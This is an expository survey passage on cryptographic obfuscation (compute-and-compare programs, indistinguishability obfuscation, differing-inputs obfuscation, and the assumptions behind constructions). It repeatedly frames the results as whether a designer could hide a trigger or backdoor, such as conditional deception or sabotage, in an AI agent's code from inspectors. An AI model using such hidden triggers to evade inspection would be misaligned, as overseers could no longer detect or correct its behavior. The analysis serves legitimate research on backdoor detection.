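Goldwasser and Kalai proved that every obfuscator for point functions remains secure even when the attacker has independent auxiliary input, meaning extra information that doesn't depend on the function being hidden. Their filter functions cannot be obfuscated in that setting.

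### From one secret input to a secret condition

Many different inputs can trigger a rare behavior. A conjunction, for example, checks whether certain input bits have certain values and ignores the others. If it fixes 128 bits of a 1,000-bit input, it accepts 2^872 different inputs, yet a random input passes with probability only 2^−128. In *Obfuscating Conjunctions under Entropic Ring LWE*, Brakerski, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues showed how to obfuscate conjunctions under a nonstandard variant of the LWE assumption.

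Wichs and Zirdelis (2017), in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, covered a much larger class under LWE itself. A compute-and-compare program has a function f and a target value y inside it:

CC[f, y](x) = 1 if f(x) = y, and 0 otherwise.

Here f can be any function that a polynomial-size circuit computes. If f returns its input unchanged, the program is a password check. If f picks out certain bits of the input, the program is a conjunction. Another example is a program that decrypts a message and checks whether it equals a secret value, without revealing the decryption key.

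The theorem requires y to be hard to guess even for someone who knows f. More precisely, y must have pseudo-entropy of at least λ^ε, where λ is the security parameter and ε is any positive constant. This means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish y from a value with at least that many bits of true unpredictability. Under LWE, there is then an efficient simulator for which

Obf(CC[f, y]) ≈ Sim(size of f, input length, output length),

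where ≈ means computationally indistinguishable. The simulator doesn't even need to run the program. This implies a version of VBB security that holds on average over the random choice of f and y, rather than for every program separately.

Goyal, Koppula and Waters (2017) independently obtained essentially the same result in *Lockable Obfuscation*. Their obfuscated program releases a stored message when the output of f equals a random "lock value", and otherwise outputs a rejection symbol. The code hides f and the message, apart from their sizes. Wichs and Zirdelis also give a version with a stored message, so the two papers show how to hide both the condition and what the program does when it holds.

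A small example with ordinary numbers gives the idea behind the construction. Suppose the target y is 101 and all sums are modulo 1,000. For each of the three output positions, the obfuscator picks one number to represent 0 and another to represent 1. It picks them at random, except that the numbers representing 101 must add up to zero:

| Position | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
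| 1 | 417 | 238 |
| 2 | 591 | 860 |
| 3 | 705 | 171 |

If f(x) = 101, the sum is 238 + 591 + 171 = 1,000, which counts as zero modulo 1,000. If f(x) = 100, the sum is 238 + 591 + 705 = 1,534, which leaves 534. The real scheme uses large matrices instead of numbers and never publishes this table. The published code lets a user compute the right entries only in a form that has been multiplied by a secret matrix and has small random errors added. The user adds up the results and checks whether the total is close to zero.

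The obfuscator has to calculate one entry, such as 171, from the others. Which entries it uses depends on y, so if y is unpredictable enough, the result looks random. LWE then implies that the published matrices are indistinguishable from random ones independent of f and y.

This basic scheme works only for a restricted class of functions f and requires y to be very unpredictable. Wichs and Zirdelis remove the restriction on f with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The obfuscator publishes an encrypted f, the user computes an encryption of f(x), and the obfuscated part only has to decrypt the result and compare it with y. They also let y be less unpredictable by first stretching y with a pseudorandom generator.

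The theorem implies that an efficient inspector with the full code can't tell a check that has a trigger from one that almost certainly has none. For example, suppose two compute-and-compare programs use the same random 128-bit y. In one, f returns its input unchanged, so the program accepts exactly one input. In the other, f always returns zeros, so the program accepts nothing unless y happens to be all zeros. If the designer pads both functions to the same size, both obfuscated programs are indistinguishable from the output of the same simulator, and therefore from each other.

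### Whether dangerous behavior is hard to hide

The unobfuscatable signature schemes, encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions all contain a component like D, which reveals a secret to anyone who has the program's code. The auxiliary-input proofs put that component in the auxiliary input instead of the program. A program that checks for one rare input has no such component.

This pattern is a problem for inspectors because a trigger is much more like a password check than like D. In *Obfuscation for Evasive Functions*, Barak, Bitansky and colleagues (2014) call a family of programs "evasive" if, for every fixed input, a program drawn at random from the family almost certainly outputs 0. This also describes a well-chosen trigger reasonably well. Wichs and Zirdelis cite the same paper for a proof that VBB obfuscation with auxiliary input is impossible for some evasive families, but compute-and-compare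 programs already give a designer a wide choice of conditions that can be hidden.

No behavior that a safety reviewer would ordinarily look for, such as deceiving users or sabotaging work under particular conditions, is known to be unobfuscatable. The nearest candidate might be an agent that recognizes copies of itself by running each program it receives through a secret test. That is close to what D does, and an inspector could trigger the agent's reaction to a copy by submitting the agent's own code. But this is only an analogy, and a designer could avoid the problem by leaving out the self-recognition.

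The positive results hide only a condition and a stored message, not an agent's whole behavior, and they depend on unproved assumptions. According to *Lockable Obfuscation from Circularly Insecure Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2022), all earlier constructions of lockable obfuscation needed either LWE or iO. If someone found an efficient attack on LWE, the 2017 proofs would no longer give any assurance, although point functions could still be hidden under other assumptions.

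The theorem also does not guarantee that the presence of a compute-and-compare check stays hidden. An inspector might well recognize the matrices and ask why an agent needs them. The designer could answer that they never affect the output, and if the LWE assumption holds, the inspector could not efficiently verify this from the code alone.

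## What indistinguishability obfuscation promises and what it leaves visible

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) stops a reader from telling which of two equivalent programs the obfuscated code came from. It puts no other direct limit on what the reader can learn from the code. For some programs this guarantee hides almost nothing, but for others it is enough to protect a secret key.

### The definition

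An indistinguishability obfuscator O must meet the first two conditions for VBB obfuscation: O(C) computes the same function as C, and it is at most polynomially larger. Barak and colleagues replaced the third condition with a new one. It concerns pairs of circuits, C1 and C2, that have equal size k and give the same output on every input. For each efficient algorithm A, some negligible function α must satisfy the following bound for all such pairs:

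|Pr[A(O(C1)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C2)) = 1]| ≤ α(k).

Even a reader who knows both C1 and C2 can't tell which one the obfuscator started from. The definition involves no simulator and no comparison with black-box access.

Waters and Sahai (2013), in *How to Use Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, give the example of a(b + c) and ab + ac, which as circuits are x AND (y OR z) and (x AND y) OR (x AND z). Both output 1 on the same three of the eight possible inputs. The first has two gates and the second has three, so the definition, which requires equal sizes, doesn't yet cover them. ANDing the first circuit's output with itself adds the missing gate without changing the function. The guarantee still means little for circuits this small, because a negligible function only has to become small as k grows. A designer would pad both circuits much further, so that their size acts as the security parameter.

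Jain, Lin and Sahai explain the idea through canonical forms in *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (2022). The polynomial (x + y)^16 − (x − y)^16 expands to a sum of eight terms, and publishing the expansion reveals nothing about how the author first wrote the polynomial. For polynomials in many variables, though, the expansion can be exponentially long. They describe iO as a "pseudocanonical" form. Its output varies randomly, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish the outputs for two equivalent programs.

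### Why the impossibility proof does not apply

In the proof against VBB obfuscation, a reader distinguishes a program that contains C, which has a trigger, from one that contains Z, which outputs only zeros. These programs compute different functions, so iO doesn't require their obfuscated versions to be indistinguishable. The unobfuscatable family doesn't rule out iO either. A reader can recover the original source of a program in this family from any working version, but an indistinguishability obfuscator may reveal that source because it is the same for every version and doesn't help tell them apart.

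Barak and colleagues also observed that an inefficient indistinguishability obfuscator certainly exists. It goes through all circuits of the same size as the input circuit in a fixed order and outputs the first one that computes the same function, so it gives the same output for any two equivalent circuits of equal size. The search takes far too long for circuits of any useful size.

If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, the search would be efficient and obfuscation would be easy. But obfuscation would then protect no trigger or key, because an inspector could also efficiently find an input on which a given circuit outputs 1, if one exists.

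Komargodski, Moran and colleagues, in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, showed that this situation is close to the only exception. If efficient iO exists, and some problem in NP defeats every efficient randomized algorithm at all but finitely many input lengths, then one-way functions exist. When the obfuscator never changes a program's function, the argument is short. Let f(r) be the obfuscated version of Z that results from the random choices r, and suppose that someone could invert f. To find out whether a circuit C ever outputs 1, they would obfuscate C, with Z padded to the same size, and try to invert the result:

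- If C never outputs 1, it is equivalent to Z. Its obfuscated version looks like one of Z's, so the inverter has a fair chance of finding an r that produces it.
- If C outputs 1 on some input, no r can produce its obfuscated version, because every obfuscated version of Z outputs only zeros.

Inverting f would therefore reveal whether a circuit has a trigger, and deciding that is as hard as any problem in NP. Obfuscators that occasionally alter the function need a longer proof, in which Komargodski and colleagues obfuscate the circuit twice.

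### As good as any other obfuscator

Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, proposed a different standard. They asked that an obfuscated program leak as little as any other program of similar size that computes the same function. Formally, for every efficient learner L there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for any equivalent C1 and C2 of equal size,

L(O(C1)) ≈ S(C2),

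where ≈ again means computationally indistinguishable. Whatever L learns from the obfuscated program, S could have learned from any equivalent one.

They proved that for efficient obfuscators this standard is equivalent to iO. iO implies the standard because S can obfuscate C2 and run L on the result. O(C1) and O(C2) are indistinguishable, so L's outputs on them are too. The obfuscator must be efficient because S runs it, which rules out the exhaustive search above.

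Barak and colleagues also argued that iO, applied to a program with enough padding, hides anything that another obfuscator could hide. Suppose that an obfuscator O′ can hide a certain fact about a program C with 1,000 gates, and that O′(C) has a million gates. If C is padded to a million gates, it has the same size as O′(C) and computes the same function, so applying iO to each gives indistinguishable results. Anyone who holds O′(C) could apply iO to it themselves, so iO(O′(C)) reveals nothing that O′(C) did not. Applying iO to the padded C must therefore hide the fact as well. The designer only needs to add enough padding, and doesn't need to know how O′ works or even whether anyone has invented it.

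By the same argument, if LWE holds, a general indistinguishability obfuscator with enough padding also hides the compute-and-compare conditions of the previous section.

The weakness is that the guarantee is relative. If no obfuscator of similar output size can hide a fact, iO may reveal it, and Goldwasser and Rothblum say their definition gives "no absolute guarantee". They illustrate this with ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test the input bits one at a time in a fixed order. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, and reducing a diagram to that form is easy. This reduction is a perfect best-possible obfuscator for diagrams. It removes every trace of how the programmer drew the original, but the smallest diagram for a password check is a chain of tests that reveals the password. A circuit that is not a diagram might still hide the password, so the example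 doesn't conflict with the obfuscators for password checks.

iO unconditionally hides anything that has no effect on the output, such as the embarrassing comments and signs of bugs that Goldwasser and Rothblum mention. Barak and colleagues proved that iO is also incompatible with even a very weak kind of software watermark, if the mark leaves the program's function unchanged. Obfuscating the marked program gives a result indistinguishable from an obfuscated copy of the unmarked program, padded to the same size, so the mark cannot reliably survive. An inspector therefore could not rely on such marks to trace a design to its maker.

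### Why the reader's computing power has to be limited

The definition allows a reader with unlimited time to tell two obfuscated programs apart. A perfect obfuscator would prevent this by producing exactly the same distribution of outputs for both programs. A statistical obfuscator would make the two distributions so close that even unlimited computation would hardly help.

Goldwasser and Rothblum gave strong evidence that no efficient obfuscator can do either for general circuits. Their result already applies to 3-CNF formulas, which are ANDs of clauses, each of which is an OR of three variables or their negations. Suppose that an efficient perfect obfuscator for such formulas exists, and that someone wants to prove that a formula φ outputs 0 on every input. They take a formula ψ of the same size that obviously always outputs 0, and look for random choices r and r′ such that

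O(φ; r) = O(ψ; r′).

If φ always outputs 0, the two distributions are identical, so such a pair exists. If φ ever outputs 1, no pair exists, because the obfuscated formulas compute different functions. The pair is therefore a short, easily checked proof that φ always outputs 0. Most complexity theorists doubt that every formula that always outputs 0 has such a proof.

If statistical obfuscators exist, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly hard problem classes built on NP, and theorists generally expect all its levels to be different. Volkovich (2021), in *The Final Nail in the Coffin of Statistically-Secure Obfuscator*, gave an elementary proof and extended the result to imperfect obfuscators. Nevin (2026), in *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation Are NP-Hard*, concludes that the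 computational version is the best possible without restricting which circuits the obfuscator must handle.

### How a promise about identical programs protects a key

Sahai and Waters found a way to use iO to protect a secret key inside a program, even though every equivalent program seems to need the same key. They call it punctured programming, and in their slides they describe it as surgically removing key elements without changing the program's inputs and outputs.

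The method uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. Anyone who holds its key K can choose an input x₀ and make a punctured key that computes the function on every input except x₀. The function's output at x₀ looks random to someone who has only the punctured key.

One standard construction of a puncturable pseudorandom function is a binary tree. The key is a random string at the root. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer random-looking one, turns the string at each node into one string for each of its two children. The function's output on 101 is the string reached by going right, left, right from the root. The key punctured at 101 consists of the strings at nodes 0, 11 and 100 instead of the one at the root. Node 0 leads to four outputs, node 11 to two and node 100 to one, which covers every input except 101. For 128-bit inputs, a punctured key consists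 of 128 strings, and it reveals which input is missing.

With such a function F, Sahai and Waters could carry out Diffie and Hellman's plan of publishing an obfuscated private-key encryption program. The program takes a message bit m and a random 128-bit string r. It stretches r to a 256-bit string t = G(r) with a pseudorandom generator G, and outputs

(t, F_K(t) XOR m).

The owner, who has K, computes F_K(t) and recovers m. The security proof starts from a real encrypted message and changes it in steps that no efficient reader can notice:

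1. Replace t with a completely random 256-bit string t*. The reader doesn't know r, so G's output looks random to them anyway.
2. Replace K in the published program with a key punctured at t*. G has at most 2^128 outputs, so the chance that t* is one of them is at most 2^128 / 2^256 = 2^−128. Otherwise the program never needs F_K(t*), and the change leaves its function exactly as it was. With both versions padded to the same size, iO makes the change undetectable.
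3. Replace F_K(t*) with a random bit. The reader now has only the punctured key, so they can't tell the difference.

After the third step, the encrypted message contains no information about m. Since no efficient reader could have noticed any of the changes, the original message must also hide m from such readers. The punctured key and program are used only in the proof, and iO ensures that the real program is just as safe.

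This doesn't contradict the existence of encryption schemes that reveal their keys to anyone with the code. The argument requires a program designed so that the one value that matters can be removed from its key without changing any output. It also requires one-way functions, which are used to build the generator and the puncturable function. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) combines the same tools to prove that efficient inspectors can fail to detect triggers.

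### Programs that behave differently on some inputs

Most inspectors want to know whether a design is clean or has a trigger added. The two versions produce different outputs on at least one input, so the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) does not cover such pairs.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation (diO), which covers circuits that differ only on inputs that are hard to find. In a common form of the definition, an efficient process produces two circuits C0 and C1, perhaps with extra information about them. If no efficient algorithm given all of this can find an input x with C0(x) ≠ C1(x), except with negligible probability, then no efficient algorithm with the same extra information can distinguish the obfuscated circuits O(C0) and O(C1). So if an inspector couldn't find the trigger even with both the clean and altered versions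 unobfuscated, diO must hide which of the two obfuscated versions they have.

If two circuits differ on only a few inputs, ordinary iO already guarantees that anyone who can tell their obfuscated versions apart can find an input on which they differ. Boyle, Chung and Pass proved this in *On Extractability Obfuscation* using a binary search. Suppose C0 and C1 take 64-bit inputs and differ only on an unknown input x*, and some reader can tell their obfuscated versions apart. We can build a third circuit that acts like C0 on the first half of all inputs and like C1 on the second half. If x* is in the first half, the third circuit is equivalent to C0. The reader then can't tell the obfuscated versions of those two circuits apart, so they must be able to tell the third circuit's from C1's. If x* is in the second half, the third circuit is equivalent to C1, and the reader can only tell it from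 C0. We can therefore find which half contains x* by obfuscating the circuits many times and recording the reader's answers. Repeating this on the remaining half leaves only x* after 64 rounds.

Anyone who can tell the obfuscated programs apart can therefore use the two originals to find the input on which they differ. Suppose that C1 recognizes its trigger the way a login system recognizes a password, by comparing f(x) with a stored value, where f is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. Finding the trigger from the code would require inverting f. So if iO and such functions exist, an efficient inspector cannot distinguish the obfuscated C1 from an obfuscated clean version of the same original size.

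With several differing inputs, each step of the search may split the reader's advantage between the two halves. It also splits the differing inputs, so at least one half keeps roughly the same advantage per differing input. For example, with an advantage of 0.1 and 10 differing inputs, the search follows every half that keeps about 0.01 per differing input, and it ends at an input where the reader's advantage is still measurable. With 2^100 differing inputs, the average would be about 10^−31, which is too small to measure, so the search fails.

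The theorem does not cover realistic triggers such as a secret phrase that works whatever text surrounds it, because a design with such a trigger differs from the clean version on an enormous number of inputs. To hide the trigger, a designer would have to rely on a condition simple enough for a compute-and-compare obfuscator, a proof tailored to the program, or diO itself.

General differing-inputs obfuscation (diO) is doubtful. In *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, Garg, Gentry and colleagues consider a circuit C0 that always outputs 0 and a circuit C1 that outputs 1 when its input is a message with a valid digital signature. Both contain only the public key for checking signatures, so nobody without the signing key can find an input on which they differ. But suppose the reader also gets an obfuscated helper program that contains the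 signing key. The helper takes any circuit as input, computes a short digest of its code, signs the digest, runs the circuit on the digest and signature, and returns the one-bit result. It outputs 0 for an obfuscated C0 and 1 for an obfuscated C1, so the reader can tell them apart.

This is a counterexample to diO only if the helper doesn't reveal a valid signature, because a reader with a signature could find a differing input. In black-box use, each call to the helper leaks one bit about a new signature, too little to recover any of them. Garg and colleagues conjecture that some obfuscator can protect the signatures equally well when the reader has the helper's obfuscated code. If they are right, general diO with extra information does not exist. They could not prove the conjecture, but anyone who broke a specific version of it could demonstrate the attack, and they knew of none. There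 is no similarly direct way to check an attack on diO.

The result does little to help an inspector, because the inspector has no reason to expect a helper built by someone with the signing key. Garg and colleagues say that diO may still be a reasonable assumption for particular programs with particular extra information. A designer who relies on it would have to justify it case by case.

### What stays visible

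An inspector can still see the output on every input they try, including a trigger if they happen to hit one.

The size of the code is also visible. A designer can disguise a small program's size by padding it, but iO provides no way to make a large program look small. The guarantee applies only to programs that were the same size before obfuscation.

Obfuscation can leave a program's running time visible. A circuit evaluates all its gates on every input, so its running time reveals little beyond its size, but an ordinary program may take longer on some inputs than on others. When Boyle and colleagues extend their definition to such programs and let them stop early, they count two programs as different if the programs take different numbers of steps to give the same output. An inspector could therefore notice that a program spends unusually long on a certain kind of input. The designer can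 prevent this by making every run take as long as the slowest one, which requires extra computation.

Calls to outside services can stay visible too. Goldwasser and Rothblum studied circuits that check a password by querying an external random function on the user's input joined to a fixed string. Two such circuits can compute the same function with different fixed strings. But an obfuscated copy must still send the right queries to get the right answers, and anyone who watches the queries can read off the string. Obfuscating an agent's code would likewise not hide a request that the agent must send in readable form to a remote service.

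Usually the inspector can also see that someone has obfuscated the code, because known general-purpose constructions wrap the program in a large amount of cryptographic machinery. The definition of iO does not require the output to look obfuscated, and the smallest equivalent circuit or the reduced decision diagram could pass for ordinary careful work. But the definition also does not require the output to look like something a programmer or a training process would produce. An inspector who can't tell whether a visibly obfuscated design contains a trigger can still refuse to approve it.

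## How indistinguishability obfuscation is built and how its assumptions have fared

Every efficient construction of iO relies on assumptions that certain problems are hard, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. If one of those problems turns out to be easy, the proof that the obfuscator hides anything fails. Confidence that hiding is possible therefore depends on how well these assumptions have survived attempts to break them.

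### The 2013 candidate and the attacks on it

The 2013 candidate by Garg, Gentry, Halevi, Raykova, Sahai and Waters relied on multilinear maps, which were then very new. A multilinear map lets someone publish numbers in encoded form. Anyone can add the encoded numbers, multiply them up to a fixed number of times and test whether a result is zero, but nobody should be able to read the numbers. The obfuscator turns a program into a sequence of pairs of encoded matrices. To run the program, the user picks one matrix from each pair according to an input bit, multiplies the chosen matrices and tests the result for zero.

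This worked directly only for circuits with few layers. To cover all circuits, Garg and colleagues used homomorphic encryption to let the user run an encrypted version of the program. The obfuscated part only had to check the user's computation and decrypt the result.

The zero test was the weak point of the known multilinear maps. When it returned zero, it also gave the user a small leftover number that depended on the secrets. Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, in *Evasive LWE*, describe "zeroizing" attacks, in which an attacker uses these leftovers to collect many equations in small secret values and solves them. For example, if two leftovers show that 3u + 2v = 31 and u + v = 12, then u = 7 and v = 5. The attacker could solve the equations because they held exactly, without the added noise that can make such equations very hard to solve.

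Many other constructions followed, and Jain and colleagues found recurring faults in them. Most relied on a conjecture that the whole scheme was secure rather than on a simple assumption. Others relied on an assumption invented solely to make the proof work. Most also went through cycles in which cryptanalysts broke a scheme or its assumption and the designers patched it.

Researchers responded by reducing the number of multiplications that the map had to support. They reduced it to three, but the only candidates for three-way maps already had known attacks. They then reduced it to two, which well-studied elliptic curves can support, by adding new kinds of pseudorandom generators. Cryptanalysts broke some of those generators as well.

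Some multilinear maps have not been broken. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Ring Key-Homomorphic Weak PRFs* (2025), Montgomery and Patranabis showed how to build iO from a map that Ma and Zhandry proposed in 2018. They knew of no successful attack on the map, but this is only weak evidence that it is secure, because other candidates have been broken.

### From a slightly shorter table to a full obfuscator

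The construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai starts from the complete table of a program's outputs, which hides everything else but has 2^n entries for n input bits. Fortunately, the designer doesn't have to shrink it to a usable size in one step. It is enough to have an obfuscator that takes as long as writing out the table but produces something a little shorter, with a size of about

2^(n(1−ε)) for some small constant ε > 0.

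Cryptographers call this exponentially efficient iO, or xiO. With n = 20 and ε = 0.1, the table has about a million entries, and the size of the xiO output is about 2^18 (262,144) times a factor that depends on the size of the program.

Functional encryption connects xiO to full iO. In a functional encryption scheme, the owner can issue a key for a particular function F. Someone who applies this key to an encryption of x learns F(x) and nothing else about x. For example, a mail server could use such a key to check whether an encrypted message is spam without being able to read the message.

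To obfuscate a program C, the designer publishes a ciphertext that contains C and an empty string, along with a key for each input bit. The first key turns the ciphertext into two others, one containing C with the string 0 and one containing C with the string 1. Someone who wants to run C on 101 keeps the ciphertext for 1 and applies the second key to get ciphertexts for 10 and 11. They then apply the third key to the ciphertext for 10 to get the one for 101, and a final key reveals C(101). The user can run C on any input this way without seeing C.

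Each key has to produce two ciphertexts for the next level. If producing one took as long as the computation that the next key performs, the work would at least double at every level, and a program with 64 input bits would take at least 2^64 times as much work to run. The method is efficient only if encryption takes substantially less time than that computation, and the shorter output of xiO leads to encryption schemes with this property.

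The security proof moves from one program to an equivalent program one input at a time, so 64-bit inputs require about 2^64 steps. If an attacker could gain an advantage of 2^−64 at each step, the total could reach 1. Jain and colleagues therefore assume that every efficient attacker's advantage is subexponentially small, meaning below 2^(−k^c) for some constant c > 0, where k is the security parameter. This is stronger than the usual assumption that the advantage is negligible.

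### Making the computation simple

Jain and colleagues still need an xiO scheme, and general circuits are too complicated to handle directly. They replace each output C(x) with a randomized encoding, a string from which anyone can compute C(x) but learn nothing else about C. Even if C is complex, a circuit in the class NC0 can produce the encoding. In NC0 circuits, each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits, however large the circuit is.

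Each encoding is secure only if it uses fresh random bits. There are 2^n inputs, so a list of all the random bits would be longer than the table. The designer instead stores a short seed and expands it with a pseudorandom generator. The generator must also be in NC0, or the whole computation would no longer be simple.

The assumption about simple pseudorandom generators is that some NC0 generator can stretch n bits to n^(1+τ) bits, for some constant τ > 0, with output that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. If τ = 0.2, a million seed bits become about 16 million. One possible design computes each output bit by XORing three seed bits with the AND of two others, using a different choice of seed bits each time. Goldreich proposed generators of this general kind around 2000, and complexity theorists and cryptographers have studied them since.

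The task is now to encrypt the program and the seed so that anyone can recover the table of encodings but learn nothing else.

### What pairings can compute

A pairing group provides most of this encryption. The obfuscator encodes a secret number x as g^x, where g is a public element of a group of prime order p. For suitable groups, which people build from elliptic curves, nobody knows an efficient way to recover a random x from g^x on an ordinary computer. But anyone can multiply g^x by g^y to get g^(x+y), which adds the hidden numbers. A pairing e also lets them multiply two hidden numbers:

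e(g^x, g^y) = h^(xy).

The result is in a different group, generated by h, and nobody can use it in another pairing. A user can therefore evaluate degree-2 polynomials in the hidden numbers, such as 3xy + z. If the answer is 0 or 1, they can read it by comparing the result with h^0 and h^1.

For security, Jain and colleagues use the decision linear assumption, which Boneh, Boyen and Shacham introduced in 2004. It says that for random x, y, r, s and z,

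(g^x, g^y, g^(xr), g^(ys), g^(r+s)) ≈ (g^x, g^y, g^(xr), g^(ys), g^z).

The assumption is that someone who sees the first four elements can't efficiently tell whether the fifth encodes r + s or an unrelated random number. Cryptographers had used it in many other schemes before anyone applied it to obfuscation.

Degree 2 is too low for the known generators. XORing two bits already takes degree 2, because x XOR y = x + y − 2xy. The generators need output bits that depend on at least five seed bits, which can require polynomials of degree 5. Earlier researchers had tried to solve this problem with higher-degree maps or untested generators.

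### Hiding the seed in noisy equations

Jain, Lin and Sahai closed the gap by preparing the secret input before encoding it. They split it into a public part, which can appear in the polynomials at any constant degree, and a private part, which can appear only at degree 2. The public part must not reveal the seed.

They get this from learning parity with noise (LPN) over a large field. Let A be a random public matrix, s a secret vector and e an error vector that is zero in most positions but random in the others. The assumption says that

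(A, sA + e) ≈ (A, u),

where u is completely random and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime p. LPN differs from LWE in its errors. In LWE, every equation has a small error, while in LPN most equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong. The arithmetic must use the same p as the pairing groups, which is why the field has to be large.

To hide a seed σ, the obfuscator publishes

b = sA + e + σ.

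Since sA + e looks random, b reveals nothing useful about σ. Rearranging gives b − sA = σ + e, which is the seed with errors in a few places. A user could run the generator on b − sA and get almost all of the outputs right.

This is still a degree-5 polynomial in s. But the obfuscator can also store all products of up to three entries of s in the private part. Any product of five entries is then a product of two stored values, so the polynomial has degree 2 in those values. If s has 100 entries, there are 176,851 such products, including the constant 1. This number depends on the length of s, not the seed, so it is relatively small when the seed is long enough.

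The obfuscator must also correct the wrong outputs. If 5 in every 1,000 are wrong, a 20 × 20 table of corrections has about two nonzero entries out of 400. A table with two nonzero entries can be written as the product of a 20 × 2 matrix and a 2 × 20 matrix, which together have only 80 entries. The obfuscator encodes these two matrices, and the user multiplies them to recover the corrections. Each entry of the product is a sum of products of two hidden numbers, so it also has degree 2. This compression works because the errors in LPN are sparse.

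### How later work changed the assumptions

The version that Jain, Lin and Sahai published in 2020 also needed LWE. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) explains that the 2020 version's ciphertexts were short but slow to make. Encryption has to be fast as well as compact, as the doubling problem shows, and the known way to speed it up used LWE. In their next paper, Jain, Lin and Sahai found a way to prepare the secret input quickly, which removed the need for LWE and left pairings, large-field LPN and simple pseudorandom generators.

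Ragavan and colleagues replaced the simple generators with sparse LPN, in which each equation is the XOR of a constant number of secret bits, occasionally flipped by an error. These equations seem well suited to producing pseudorandom bits simply, except that the errors must also be generated. Generating an error that occurs once in 1,024 equations takes about ten random bits, for example by taking their AND. The construction needs errors to become rarer as the system grows, so the number of bits also grows and the generator is no longer in NC0.

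The solution was to stop requiring a uniformly random seed. The obfuscator chooses the positions of the errors in advance and stores them in compressed form. Because errors are rare, the list of positions is much shorter than the generator's output.

They also proved a more general theorem that works with either simple generators or sparse LPN, so designers could still try sparse LPN if someone broke all simple generators of the required kind. All of these versions also use pairings, which have no such substitute.

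### Looking for iO that survives quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could break pairing groups in polynomial time, so this line of constructions would fail. Most attempts to replace them use LWE, which has no known efficient quantum attack in its standard form. But standard LWE doesn't seem to be enough, because the designer has to publish extra information that lets users read the obfuscated program's outputs.

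Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, call the resulting assumptions "LWE-with-hints". Each assumption is that certain noisy equations stay secure even when the attacker receives a particular kind of hint. They found that, of the earlier assumptions of this kind for obfuscation, cryptanalysts had attacked one directly and had constructed particular cases in which each of the others fails.

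Evasive LWE is the best known of these assumptions. Let B and P be public matrices, s a secret vector, and e and e′ vectors of small errors. Suppose that sB + e and sP + e′ together look random. Evasive LWE says that sB + e will still look random if the attacker instead receives a matrix K of small numbers for which BK = P. The attacker can multiply sB + e by K to get

(sB + e)K = sP + eK.

The hope is that sP is large and random enough to hide the leftover eK, so that no zeroizing attack can begin.

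Agrawal and colleagues found cases in which it is not. In the simplest case, every entry of P is a multiple of a prime p, and all arithmetic is modulo a multiple of p. Then sP is also a multiple of p, so dividing the product sP + eK by p leaves eK as the remainder. For example, if p = 1,009 and one entry of the product is 52,505 = 52 × 1,009 + 37, the corresponding entry of eK is 37. The attacker can solve for e from enough of these entries. The starting condition still holds because its error e′ is much larger than p and hides the pattern.

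This attack works even when the attacker knows all the random choices behind P. Agrawal and colleagues also found counterexamples to versions of evasive LWE in which those choices stay secret. Two recent methods for obfuscating programs with random-looking outputs rely on these versions, and Agrawal and Yamada helped develop one of the methods. The counterexamples rely on someone choosing P or the errors maliciously, whereas an honest obfuscator would choose them itself. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the assumption is too general and propose restricted versions that might still hold. A designer could reasonably use a restricted version, but it would have little history of surviving attack.

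Hsieh and colleagues tried to design a hint that reveals less to the attacker. They start from a homomorphic encryption scheme in which an encryption of zero has the form C = BR, where B is the public key and R is a random matrix of small numbers. Their hint is a random R that satisfies this equation for a particular C. Multiplying B by R gives the attacker exactly C, with no leftover error, and the attacker could already compute C from the published equations. The hint also looks random on its own.

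They call this assumption circular security with random opening, where "circular" means that some of the encrypted messages depend on the secret key. They checked it against the known methods of attack and found none that applied directly. An attack would have to combine the hint with the noisy equations in a new way. That makes the assumption a better candidate than the earlier ones, but it dates only from 2025, and people also believed the earlier ones until someone broke them.

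Another approach is to reduce how much has to be obfuscated. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) proves that an average-case form of iO for pseudorandom functions, combined with LWE, is enough to build post-quantum iO for all circuits, provided both are subexponentially secure. This doesn't conflict with the proof that pseudorandom functions cannot have VBB obfuscation with auxiliary input, because iO is a weaker guarantee. Nobody has built the required obfuscation for pseudorandom functions from LWE alone.

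*A Decade in Cryptography Research* (lakshmic5, 2026) reports that Yuval Ishai, an organizer of a July 2026 workshop on obfuscation, was fairly confident that obfuscation can exist in a world with quantum computers, but said that researchers had not yet proved this from attractive assumptions. At the same workshop, Sahai urged cryptographers to be more willing to propose new assumptions.

### A negative result about quantum programs

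Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026), in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, found a barrier to proving from falsifiable assumptions that programs for quantum computers can be hidden. An assumption is falsifiable if an efficient referee can set an attacker a challenge and decide whether the attacker has won. LWE is falsifiable because the referee knows whether the equations it sent were real or random. Evasive LWE is not, because it makes a claim about every possible way of choosing the matrices.

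Barhoush and colleagues studied a very limited form of quantum iO. It applies only to quantum circuits that reject every input, and it hides which of these circuits someone started from. They proved that certain standard kinds of proof cannot derive even this form from any true falsifiable assumption. Their theorem depends on an unproved assumption, roughly that some statements with quantum proofs cannot be checked through a short exchange of ordinary messages.

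The result rules out only proofs that use an attacker as a black box, with ordinary, honestly made ciphertexts as queries, all queries fixed in advance, and the same security parameter throughout. It doesn't cover obfuscators whose output is a quantum state.

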